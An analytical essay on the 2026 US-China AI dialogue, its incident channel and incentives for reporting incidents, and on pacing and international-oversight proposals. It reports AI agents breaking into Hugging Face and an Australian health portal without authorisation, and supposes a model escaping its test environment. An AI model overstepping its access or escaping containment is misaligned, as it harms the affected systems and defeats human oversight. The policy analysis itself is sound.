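At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gave Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gave Beijing a reason to say little. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that no government had ordered. When Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

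### Two texts and two names

The White House published its account late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the three-sentence passage on AI from each.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
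|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | Already established | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than the best humans, but President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The American name therefore doesn't mean the two governments have agreed on anything about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

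The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked it. Two days later a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still used the term "artificial intelligence".

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead, which matters more than the name. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump said that he and China both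 wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Xi, speaking at the White House, called for keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's position sounds friendlier to international control, but it doesn't show that China would let UN inspectors into its laboratories, which is much harder than supporting a role for the UN.

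### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks on the channel, described what he expected from the next meeting, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They would also be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying that the governments were still establishing the channel, more than six weeks after they announced it.

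Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so an exchange took place in the month both governments had named. But news accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

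Bessent described the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons but is less precise. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

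Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change from two months earlier, when he had wanted to leave AI alone. But he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

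### Little to steal and little to break

The September texts establish no shared laboratory or common budget, set no limits on what either country may build, and provide for no inspections or penalties. Each country openly continues its own AI development. A secret project to build AGI would therefore break no promise, and the concept of breakout time doesn't apply.

Competition over chips also continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. Taken literally, that would rule out a coalition project like MacAskill's, which puts half its computing power in allied countries.

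There is also little to free-ride on. Talks cost almost nothing compared with a frontier training run, and nobody has to pay for a model that others could use. Other countries benefit if the superpowers avoid a misunderstanding, at no extra cost to the superpowers.

Each country is still tempted to listen to the other's warnings and keep quiet about its own incidents. Suppose an alert benefits the country that receives it by 10 units and harms the sender by 2, through embarrassment and lost secrets. If each country sends one, both gain 8. A country that stays silent while the other reports gains 10. This is the same problem as in the joint fund of ten states, except that the countries contribute warnings instead of money.

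A simple response would be to withhold the next alert from a country caught hiding an incident. Hiding an incident would then save the country 2 but risk a loss of 10, so reporting would be the better choice once the chance of discovery is above 20%. But suppose an incident would reveal how capable a country's best secret model is, and the country would lose 20 by reporting it. Losing one alert would not be enough to make it report, even if discovery were certain. A channel with no other penalty would therefore work better for minor incidents than for the ones that reveal most.

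Governments have more reason to tell each other about an incident when it crosses the border. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would see the damage and might suspect the US government, so Washington would want to explain before Beijing retaliated. If a Chinese model escaped from its test environment in Shanghai but harmed nobody abroad, Beijing would have much less reason to tell Washington. Yet an escape like that might give earlier warning that a new type of model was hard to control.

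A government could also use the channel to blame a runaway agent for a deliberate attack on its rival's computers, and the rival might find this hard to disprove. Alerts would be more believable if they came with technical evidence, but that evidence could reveal how the model worked.

The military understanding is the only part of the arrangement that restricts what a government may do, and it would be easy to break. Outsiders can't see whether a person approved an attack or only watched a machine carry it out. A government could also keep a person in charge in peacetime and change the software once a war began. The pressure to do so would be strong if an AI could react faster than its operator.

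### What would count as an incident

The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what the channel might cover.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital. Triolo's much lower threshold would provide more early warnings, but it would also make each government reveal more of its companies' failures, and the important break-ins might be hard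 to spot among routine ones. Chan's threshold would be easier for both governments to accept, but it would be met only after the harm had occurred.

The two rules could treat the Hugging Face breach differently. American AI agents attacked an American company, so Triolo's rule might require Washington to tell Beijing about it. Chan's probably wouldn't unless the damage was severe. Because the channel connects only the United States and China, neither rule would help Australia, whose government said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals.

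Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Officials would presumably handle most other incidents. Triolo thought both governments would need technical staff for this, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutions.

Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, and Triolo said each would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. Companies have reasons to stay silent, such as fear of lawsuits and losing customers. If companies told their government about 70% of incidents, and the government passed on 70% of those, the other country would hear about only 49%. Domestic rules could increase reporting without further agreement between the superpowers, and they would be useful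 even if the channel failed.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both therefore have something to gain from competing, which makes limits hard to negotiate. McGuire still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in a crisis only if both sides protected the sensitive information they received.

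Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risks the "low-hanging fruit". The governments could compare their concerns and what each could do about them at home. Bessent had suggested some promising subjects, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or other non-state groups. Neither superpower gains from these, so each has more reason to be honest about them than about how advanced its models are. Sharing test methods could also develop into joint safety work, although a good test for dangerous abilities can show a rival which abilities to look for.

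### What others asked for in the same months

Employees of AI companies called for pacing frontier AI in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed three steps, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026): outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how quickly they advanced, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its competitors did.

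Pacing requires rivals to slow down together but does not require joint development. It would ease the pressure to skimp on safety that Armstrong and colleagues' race model describes, without merging the teams. But it would also create an incentive to cheat, because a company that secretly did not slow down could take its competitors' customers, and a country could gain a military advantage. Global pacing would therefore need the kind of verification that Scher and colleagues describe, whereas the dialogue needs very little.

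Amodei thought regulating frontier AI would require the United States and China to cooperate, but he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Neither government welcomed calls for restraint at first. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Trump dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. This suspicion would make it harder for either government to propose a slowdown, because the other would see the proposal as an attempt to get ahead.

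In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a permanent international body (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The body would set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks, keep a registry of serious security incidents, and eventually publish it. Developers would at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments, such as the ones six AI companies made at the White House in September, were not enough.

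This would be joint work on standards and record-keeping, with no joint development of AI. The body would need technical staff but no giant data centre. It could also fix two weaknesses of the US–China channel by letting countries such as Australia take part and by letting independent overseers report incidents that a company or government preferred to hide.

But the body would require more of its members than the dialogue does. A developer that kept its model off the internet would lose time and money to one that didn't, and countries that never reported anything could still learn from a public registry. The standards would therefore need inspections and some penalty for breaking them, which is the kind of international control that Kratsios rejects. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with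 rogue AI. The body could start without the United States, but its registry would have an obvious gap, because American companies' models caused the best-known incidents of 2026.
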